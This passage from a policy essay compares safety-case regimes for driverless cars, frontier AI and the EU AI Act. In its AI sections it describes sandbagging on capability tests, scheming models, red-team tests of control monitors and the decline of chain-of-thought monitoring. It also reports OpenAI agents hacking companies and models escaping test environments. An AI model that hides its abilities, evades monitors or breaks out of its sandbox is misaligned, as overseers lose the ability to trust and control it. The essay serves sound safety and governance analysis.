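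Both versions require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the draft's "center of gravity". The maker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulations, track tests and real roads, and that its simulations are credible. The car records safety data, and the maker monitors its fleet and reports serious events to the authorities.

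The company's safety management system needs regular audits too. Auditors look at how the company finds hazards, controls its suppliers and learns from incidents. Similar audits missed the fraud at PIP, but under the UN rules an authority also assesses the safety case and may run its own tests on the car.

The rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". They set no maximum crash rate. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on what the comparison with a human driver means, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs records in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Makers would explain how they apply the concept and take account of national differences. One maker might calculate what a model driver would do, as in Regulation 157, while another might define good driving behaviour directly.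 A later draft adds that no single approach is presumed better.

This flexibility made agreement easier, but it leaves the maker and the assessor to answer the hardest question. The forum may not adopt the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final.

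### Who gave up what

Countries with type approval had to give up much of the certainty of fixed tests. In March 2026, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the texts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This was a large concession from the country that had supplied the model driver. German inspectors, too, will have to decide whether an argument is good, which British safety regulators have found hard even with long practice.

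The regulators kept some of the old tests. One proposal would have let makers use the safety case to show that a driverless vehicle stays stable under braking and in bends. The regulators removed it in January 2026, so these vehicles still need the ordinary stability approval. Engineers have tested brakes for a century, so braking does not need a new kind of safety argument.

Britain gave up the least of its own method, because safety cases and comparisons with a careful driver were already familiar there. But it accepted that a foreign authority may approve a car's driving system for sale in Britain. Gardner expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical standard, but the 2024 Act's authorisation and licensing requirements will also apply.

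The United States has so far made no binding concession. Sidley thinks it "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its own regulations. American law requires federal car standards to be objective, as the 1972 airbag ruling showed, and a comparison with a careful driver is hard to state objectively.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the vote but listed the conflicts in detail. It argued that a ban on causing collisions ignores blocked sensors and the distance a car needs to stop. It also called review before deployment "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism", for which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff. In its view, NHTSA could instead require companies to document a safety case, and audit the documents itself, which would keep self-certification.

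The Alliance also worried about lawsuits. Safety cases, audit records and crash data would give claimants' lawyers a large body of evidence, and the Alliance asked that internal safety analyses not be used as admissions. The carmakers have an obvious interest in keeping such documents out of court, but the Pinto case suggests that engineers' doubts may be left out of the safety case for fear of a jury. A German or Japanese carmaker faces less of this pressure at home.

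The Alliance claimed that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess these safety cases as deeply as the UN text contemplates, which would include all four countries. An industry that wants less review has reason to say this, but independent critics such as Leveson and Steinzor raised the same problem about oil rigs and refineries. If authorities cannot hire enough specialists, they could end up approving safety cases because they have the right headings, as happened with the Nimrod.

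### How far the four regimes have converged

The four regimes are converging on what makes a good safety argument. Japan and Germany have accepted the safety case in a field where they used to prefer fixed requirements, and even the American bills include one. The regimes have converged much less on who judges the argument and when. A British, German or Japanese official must be satisfied before a driverless car carries passengers, whereas in Georgia a company can start once it has met the ordinary legal conditions. The 1998 treaty allows this difference to continue because American approval, where it exists, does not give a car recognition abroad.

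The countries have probably converged more because the technology is new than because their national habits have changed. Even German law relies on an argument about the particular machine when no settled standard exists. The agreement on safety cases may therefore weaken as countries gain experience. China is already basing a national regulation on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. Countries that prefer pass/fail tests will then have data from real fleets to help write them.

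## Safety cases for frontier AI

Under the new UN rules, a company that wants to sell driverless cars in Britain, Germany or Japan will have to convince an authority with a safety case. Frontier AI developers have taken up safety cases without being required to. Since 2024, researchers have adapted the British form to AI models, and American companies have written it into their own policies, but the companies still judge their safety cases themselves.

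### From British industry to AI laboratories

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen proposed that AI developers justify the safety of their models as six British industries already did, using the review by Sujan and colleagues as their source for British practice. They wanted developers to rule out catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and described four arguments developers could use. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures such as monitoring would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Fourth, if a model became too advanced for people to judge, the developer might have to defer to other AI systems that had proved to be credible advisers.

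The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, began a research programme on safety cases in August 2024. It took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. AISI reasoned that capability tests were enough for existing models because these could not yet cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Much more capable models would need other arguments, and AISI admitted that nobody could yet write a full safety case for them. Researchers still disagreed about whether such a model would try to subvert its safety measures. AISI therefore planned to write "sketches" of the argument a developer might one day make, filling the gaps with guesses about future experiments.

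Two months later, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explained how a safety case would differ from the safety frameworks developers were already publishing. A framework might promise stronger safeguards for any model above a capability threshold. A developer can comply by showing that its model is below the threshold, but in a safety case it must also explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. Everyone assumes the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

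Buhl and colleagues illustrated this with a case for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times stricter than ONR's guideline for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more, though it applies to larger disasters. The evidence includes experts' views on which capabilities are dangerous, test results, a report from outsiders who tried to misuse the model and a forecast of future improvements. None of the evidence gives a failure rate, so a reader cannot tell whether it supports 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sound, but their example shows that the available evidence fell far short of the kind of objective they thought a developer might set.

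### The cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, then worked out the inability argument for hacking. Their *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model's hacking skills pose no unacceptable risk. It uses Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that, like GSN, divides a large claim into smaller ones.

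The developer first lists risk models, which are accounts of how somebody could use the AI model to do harm. Testers cannot let the AI model attack a real hospital, for example, so for each risk model they devise a proxy task that requires similar skills. They then set the conditions under which the AI model will attempt the task, and finally connect the results to the claim. The table applies these steps to an invented example.

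| Step | Example | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack | The developer has said what "unacceptable" means |
| Risk model | A criminal with little training uses it to break into a hospital's network | The list includes every serious form of misuse |
| Proxy task | Find and exploit a flaw planted in a copy of such a network | Anyone able to carry out the attack could also do the task |
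| Evaluation setting | The model works alone for ten hours with ordinary hacking tools | Attackers will not have better tools or more time |
| Result | The model fails all 50 attempts | It failed because it lacks the ability |

The proxy task should be easier than the real attack, because failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A developer can strengthen the upper steps by asking more experts to look for missing risk models or by choosing an easier task, but the inference in the last row, from failure to inability, is harder to strengthen.

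The difficulty is partly statistical. If the model fails all 50 independent attempts, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 6 per cent. This is because a model that succeeds with probability *p* fails all 50 with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.058. At that rate, a criminal who also made 50 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of breaking in at least once. Running more tests would lower the upper bound on the success rate, but would cost more.

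More tests do not help if the testers never see the model's full ability. A better prompt, better tools or a little extra training may let it do something it seemed unable to do. A capable model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a February 2025 post for AISI, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues named both as open problems. The last step in the template is therefore the weakest, since it becomes less reliable as models improve.

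Feakins and colleagues also found a logical gap in the template. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template places evidence directly beneath this claim, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer who doubts the claim has no stated reasoning to examine, although the notation is meant to show that reasoning.

AISI called the template a proof of concept. It said that a full safety case for a current system would also include arguments about the organisation, for example that it has a good safety culture and staff with the right training.

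### Arguments that expire

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm holds only while that remains true. The imaginary case by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a margin for a year of expected progress in prompts and tools, and for some further training of the model. Once users exceed either part of this margin, the developer must write a new case, even if it has not changed the model.

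In less than two years, OpenAI reached the point where it could hardly argue that its AI was unable to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in the company's framework. Over the same summer, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

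Researchers had already prepared arguments for more capable models. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, then at the evaluation company Apollo Research, led a study of how to argue that a model will not cause harm by scheming. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* describes three things a developer can try to show: that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could scheme but could do no serious harm that way, or that control measures would stop it even if it tried to cause such harm.

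In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and others at AISI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies such controls, worked through the argument from control using the example of an AI agent that might smuggle secret data out of the AI company where it works. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, makes a version of the model that tries to steal data and runs it in a copy of the company's systems. If the monitoring catches it, the developer can argue that the real agent would fail too. This holds only if the red team's version is as skilful at stealing data as the model could be, and if the monitoring works at least as well in the real systems as in the copy. The argument therefore still includes a judgement about the limits of the model's ability.

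Two other sketches from 2025 deal with misuse and with trustworthiness. Clymer and others suggested measuring how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, then estimating how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. Buhl and others at AISI considered an AI research assistant trained through debates in which another AI points out flaws in its answers. The developer would have to show, among other things, that a model that does well in these debates is mostly honest, and that it stays honest after release.

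Control arguments can also expire. Many depend on monitors reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor in this way. If a model's written reasoning no longer reveals its plans, a monitor that used to catch misbehavior in the red team's test may miss it.

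### What developers have promised and published

Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the earliest commitments to safety cases. By August 2024 Google DeepMind's framework included a level of protection that called for a safety case tested by a red team. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case". According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, this case would identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

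Much of the work that followed concerned hypothetical models. In November 2024, for instance, Anthropic published sketches of three components of a safety case for a future, more capable model. Some later documents made arguments about real ones. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published 16 tests of whether a model could evade oversight or reason about its own situation. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and they found no worrying results in the models of the time. That October, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the reasoning. Both documents resemble parts of a safety case because they use evidence from actual models to support a stated conclusion, but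 each covers only one kind of risk.

OpenAI took up safety cases after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is scored on its results. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

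*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes fairly specific procedures in OpenAI's training guidelines. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave and how it confines and monitors the model. Another member of staff then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The senior reviewers include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. If someone finds a new fault that undermines the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

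In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases at the company. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. This is the most extensive commitment by an American developer so far. Both OpenAI documents explain how the company intends to make its arguments, but neither presents the argument for a particular model. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the procedure is sensible but cannot check whether a given safety case is convincing. They cannot read most British safety cases either.

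### The York critique

The most detailed criticism of this work came in March 2026 from the University of York, where engineers developed GSN. Feakins and Habli work on safety engineering there and Morgan is a lawyer, so they have a professional stake in the traditional method. They support safety cases for frontier AI but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method.

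Their main objection is that the proposals they reviewed start the safety argument too late, after a developer has trained and tested a model. Aircraft engineers start while designing the engine. Firing birds into a finished engine to see whether it survives is only one of many steps. The engine is safe mainly because of decisions made during design, and engineers keep revising the safety case until the engine leaves service. An AI developer could likewise ask before training whether to remove information about weapons from the data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

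Clymer's group and Buhl's both justified safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that industrial experience supports an AI safety case only if the developer uses industrial methods. Otherwise, the company has some evidence about a model on the day of release and should describe it that way. The point is sound, although the industrial record is weak evidence for safety cases, as Habli acknowledged in 2021 and Buhl and colleagues repeated.

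They also object, less convincingly, to a suggestion by Clymer's group that regulators might turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to remain flexible. But German and aviation engineers have taken roughly the approach Clymer's group suggests for decades. The main difficulty is that frontier models change too quickly for anyone to settle the argument.

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative as a GSN diagram. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events beneath it are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every step.

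For weapons, the developer would start with the cause of the risk, dangerous information in the training data. The data are too vast to clean completely, so the developer also trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect too, so the developer adds a safeguard that makes the model reason about safety rules before it replies. The developer records the remaining risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it. The risk owner must also consider side effects, since training on people's ratings can make a model more likely to flatter them.

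This makes a developer look for ways to reduce a danger at its source, which testing alone does not do. Developers still have to fill in many of the diagram's boxes, and it sets no standard for how much evidence would be enough. The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engine designer can predict from physics how a thicker blade will behave, while an AI developer learns what a change in training has done mostly by testing the resulting model. Even if developers follow York's advice, the safety argument for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than the argument for engines does.

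AI researchers had accepted part of this criticism before researchers at York made it. AISI's 2024 definition covered training as well as deployment, and Buhl and colleagues noted that in some industries work on the safety case begins before the system exists. In a February 2025 post, Buhl and colleagues at AISI described engineers consulting an evolving safety case while deciding how to train a model. Feakins and colleagues cite several such passages but find them too brief to guide anyone. AISI had a better answer on notation, writing that whatever the structure, "most crucial details will rest on scientific debate" about experiments. The York researchers are right that the cyber template should state its reasoning, but testers could not have learned from a complete diagram whether a model was hiding its abilities.

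OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly do what York wanted, because they apply while the model is still in training and require staff to act when the argument fails.

### Safety cases under time pressure

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies would write strong safety cases even with an agreed method. In January 2025 he argued that if AI able to automate AI research arrived within a few years, the technical work needed to show a very low risk of catastrophe would probably be unfinished. He thought a company was unlikely to wait for that work while its rivals carried on.

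Later that year Greenblatt objected to safety cases as a format because of how they affect a company's thinking, much as Leveson had criticised industrial safety cases for confirmation bias. He proposes that companies instead publish risk reports, with the evidence on both sides and an estimate of the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising bad safety cases.

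Their reply fairly describes good practice, but the Nimrod case showed that experienced engineers can produce a bad safety case without noticing. A risk report also lets a company say that its model is dangerous, a conclusion that would defeat the purpose of a safety case. But a company can honestly report a high risk and release the model anyway, whereas a safety case at least commits the developer to a standard the model must meet.

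Events at OpenAI give some support to Greenblatt's worry about time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about poor security months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay on 3 October that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI says it acts promptly on security reports and keeps strengthening its practices.

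OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. But the pause lasted eleven days and followed an incident, whereas Greenblatt's prediction is about a company that would have to wait, perhaps for years, because its safety argument was not good enough.

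### A safety case without a regulator

A British offshore operator needs a regulator to accept its safety case before it can operate, whereas a developer in the United States can release a frontier model without a regulator accepting its safety case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind refers such matters to its own councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

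The dissenting report in OpenAI's newer procedure directly addresses confirmation bias, and British law does not require one. Giving each senior reviewer a veto also makes it harder for a majority to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But these reviewers are the company's own executives and share its interest in releasing the model. Boeing employees were in a similar position when they checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, and Congress later forbade companies to interfere with such employees. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who assess critical safety risks at frontier developers from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law may not protect staff whose dissenting report only finds the company's argument weak.

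In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at AISI before she helped run OpenAI's safety case programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The public record does not settle who is right, but in either case a reviewer who depends on the developer for a job has more to lose by objecting than a government inspector does.

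Without a regulator, the developer also decides how safe its system must be, a standard that the law sets in Britain. Anthropic's affirmative case has to show that risks are "acceptable", but Anthropic decides what that means. Developers also find it harder to learn from other people's mistakes, because they mostly see their own safety cases. Nuclear inspectors read many safety cases and have published the faults they commonly find. Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies, on terms the companies have agreed to, and may partly fill this gap.

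A safety case can serve its internal purpose without a regulator. Lord Cullen thought it should mainly assure the operators themselves, and AISI's researchers concluded in 2025 that, for the moment, AI safety cases were probably most useful for decisions inside companies. But an organisation that writes, reviews and approves its own case has to be willing to act on bad news. The Ministry of Defence was in much the same position with the Nimrod aircraft.

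In a policy statement from about September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, the company supports state bills, including a California bill to build up independent safety assessment. A regulator that judged safety cases would need staff who understand both the models and the arguments. Few people have experience with both, and Wang had left the British government's institute to work for a developer.

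## European standards and German institutions for AI

In the European Union, a public authority can already fine a frontier AI developer that manages serious risks badly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems with a risky purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, and for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A high-risk system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the Act, as under other EU product law. General-purpose models have no such standards, so their developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

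### From legal requirement to CE mark

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells such software must manage the risks, check the training data, document the system, keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The software must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

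Article 9, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers how much risk may remain. The company must first design risks out "in as far as technically feasible", then control those it cannot eliminate and give users the information they need. Japanese machine designers follow much the same order under ISO 12100. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical limit, and the company makes the first judgement itself. It also chooses the thresholds for its tests, provided they suit the system's purpose. If it decides that the software may wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified applicants, the Act has no rule for determining whether that is too many.

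The next step is conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the company checks its own hiring software without a notified body, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. The same applies to most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, with the main exception being biometrics, such as face recognition. According to VDE, the German electrical engineers' association, a maker of biometric systems needs a notified body unless it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or official common specifications.

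Under the Act, a notified body can examine the training data and the model itself, ask for more evidence and require the maker to retrain an inadequate system, as *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains. But the maker chooses its notified body, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a public authority assesses it.

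The company then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the software's performance, and national market surveillance authorities can demand its documents or order it to withdraw the software. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment, unless the company planned and documented the change beforehand. This exception matters for AI that keeps learning in use, because the company would otherwise have to repeat the assessment with every update.

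| Example | Who checks it before sale | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition system | The maker if it has applied the relevant standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a medical device | Whoever the medical device rules require, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
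| AI safety component in an industrial machine | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### The missing standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available.

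That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to the database Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May, as did a draft on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

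EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality. It applies to any sector and is mainly for organisations that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The hiring company can use it to gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its software or the quality of its data. The implant maker PIP also had an approved quality system. The gap is more serious for makers of face recognition, who cannot assess their own conformity until standards cover the technical requirements.

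Problems in the drafts caused some of the delay. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Engineers often have no agreed method for AI that a committee could write into a standard.

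The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, as a shortcut because officials found that its concept of risk and its purpose differed from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage the risks to its objectives well and still leave applicants exposed to discrimination.

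In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will address consultation comments in the next version. A company may therefore have to use, for a time, a standard whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

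### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in its preamble are late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The Commission had wanted the duties to apply at most six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates prevent a slow committee from holding up the law indefinitely, which matters because some committee members work for companies that would benefit from delay. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance without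 them. The Commission could write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

The Omnibus also contains a generous exception for existing products. If a company sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the software without meeting the new duties as long as the design stays the same. The rule spares companies from redesigning products that were legal when launched, but also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements.

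The Omnibus takes AI in machinery, one of Germany's largest industries, out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and makers of industrial robots will then have one main set of rules to follow. Until machinery has its own AI standards, they can rely on those written for the AI Act, so the delay to those standards is a problem for this industry too.

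### Value questions and the standards committee

Even good standards may be unsuitable for some of the Act's requirements. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft Act would leave much of the real rule-making to standards bodies, including decisions that affect fundamental rights.

Hiring software may be unable both to judge applicants accurately and to recommend men and women at equal rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes recommends exactly those 80 people, which is 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To recommend 40 of each, it would have to pass over 10 qualified men and recommend 10 unqualified women. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness, but they cannot determine by measurement which kind an employer owes its applicants.

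Defenders of standards can reply that a committee need not choose a measure of fairness itself. It could require the company to choose one, justify the choice and test the software against it, within the limits set by discrimination law. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards gives this reply some support, because it says that a standard should avoid interpreting the law. But the checklist also says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. A standard that leaves the measure open breaks this requirement, while one that fixes the measure comes close to interpreting the law. If the committee leaves the measure open, the company has to write an argument for its choice, and somebody has to judge that argument.

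Critics also object to who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.

The Commission replied that standards need technical experts and that companies are the main users of standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because the Commission has no official figures of its own and outsiders cannot check whether an "independent" advises a technology company. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

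The Commission has better evidence about particular organisations. Trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. An association of small businesses leads the group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The EU helps fund their work across all fields of standardisation, giving about €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions. The Commission still concedes that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process. Small businesses may disagree with large technology companies, but they also represent industry interests.

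The dispute over secrecy concerned when a standard becomes law. EU courts have held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. The Commission argued that this right begins only when it cites a standard in the Official Journal, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* acknowledged the Commission's cooperation but said that important questions about transparency remained.

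The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case details published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness. People affected by hiring software still cannot find out who is writing the tests for it.

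### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The Commission has not asked for standards on how to do this. It instead directs developers to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

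Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that explains how it will manage risk. For every new model, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines risk tiers for each danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides which tiers it will accept. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for improvements after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

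The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the tests, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of the developer's tiers covers models that could help a novice make a known pathogen, such a condition might be a new prompting technique that draws out more of the model's abilities.

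The report is close to a British safety case because it links evidence to a claim about a particular model, and the developer has to say when the argument would expire, as British researchers recommend. The Code also has a counterpart to the French railway criterion, because a developer can do less work for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already fully assessed. But the developer decides what risk is acceptable and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and impose fines after release, which is similar to the timing of American car regulation.

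The Code also requires developers to divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For instance, one executive might own the risk of cyberattacks, while the board oversees the decision and an internal auditor checks the process. In their criticism of AI safety cases, the York engineers had asked for a named risk owner. The Code also requires that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

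A developer may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still find the demonstration inadequate. This makes sense because AI changes quickly, and a presumption would protect developers whose methods had gone out of date. It also means the AI Office needs staff who can recognise a bad argument. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, subject to the EU budget.

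### German standards, inspectors and market surveillance

German engineers started work on AI standards before the EU had an AI law. In 2020 the standards institute DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE published a national roadmap for AI standardisation. More than 570 experts contributed to the second edition, published in December 2022, which identified 116 subjects that needed standards. The roadmap gave German experts an agenda for the European and international committees.

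Several TÜV companies founded a joint venture, the TÜV AI.Lab, in 2023 to work out how to test AI systems against the EU AI Act. Their association had argued for independent tests of all high-risk AI, which would have brought its members a great deal of business. The PIP and Brumadinho cases suggest that outside testing protects people only if the inspector looks closely and can afford to refuse approval.

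Inspection companies must qualify before acting as notified bodies under the AI Act. The Omnibus introduces codes for different products and AI technologies, so a company competent to assess medical devices does not automatically qualify to assess every kind of AI inside them. To prevent a shortage, some existing notified bodies may, under certain conditions, assess AI in the products they already assess for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for those products begin, so it can help only makers who apply early.

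Germany's market surveillance law for AI, the KI-MIG, gives the central role in national enforcement to the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The government's draft left products such as medical devices to the authorities that already supervise them. This keeps expertise about each product in one place, but each of these authorities will also need some knowledge of AI.

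### Assurance cases within German practice

Some German engineers think that standards alone will not be enough. In 2022 Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering wrote about this in the magazine of KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. They recommended assurance cases for new technologies with which engineers have too little experience, which is where the German approach has always been weakest.

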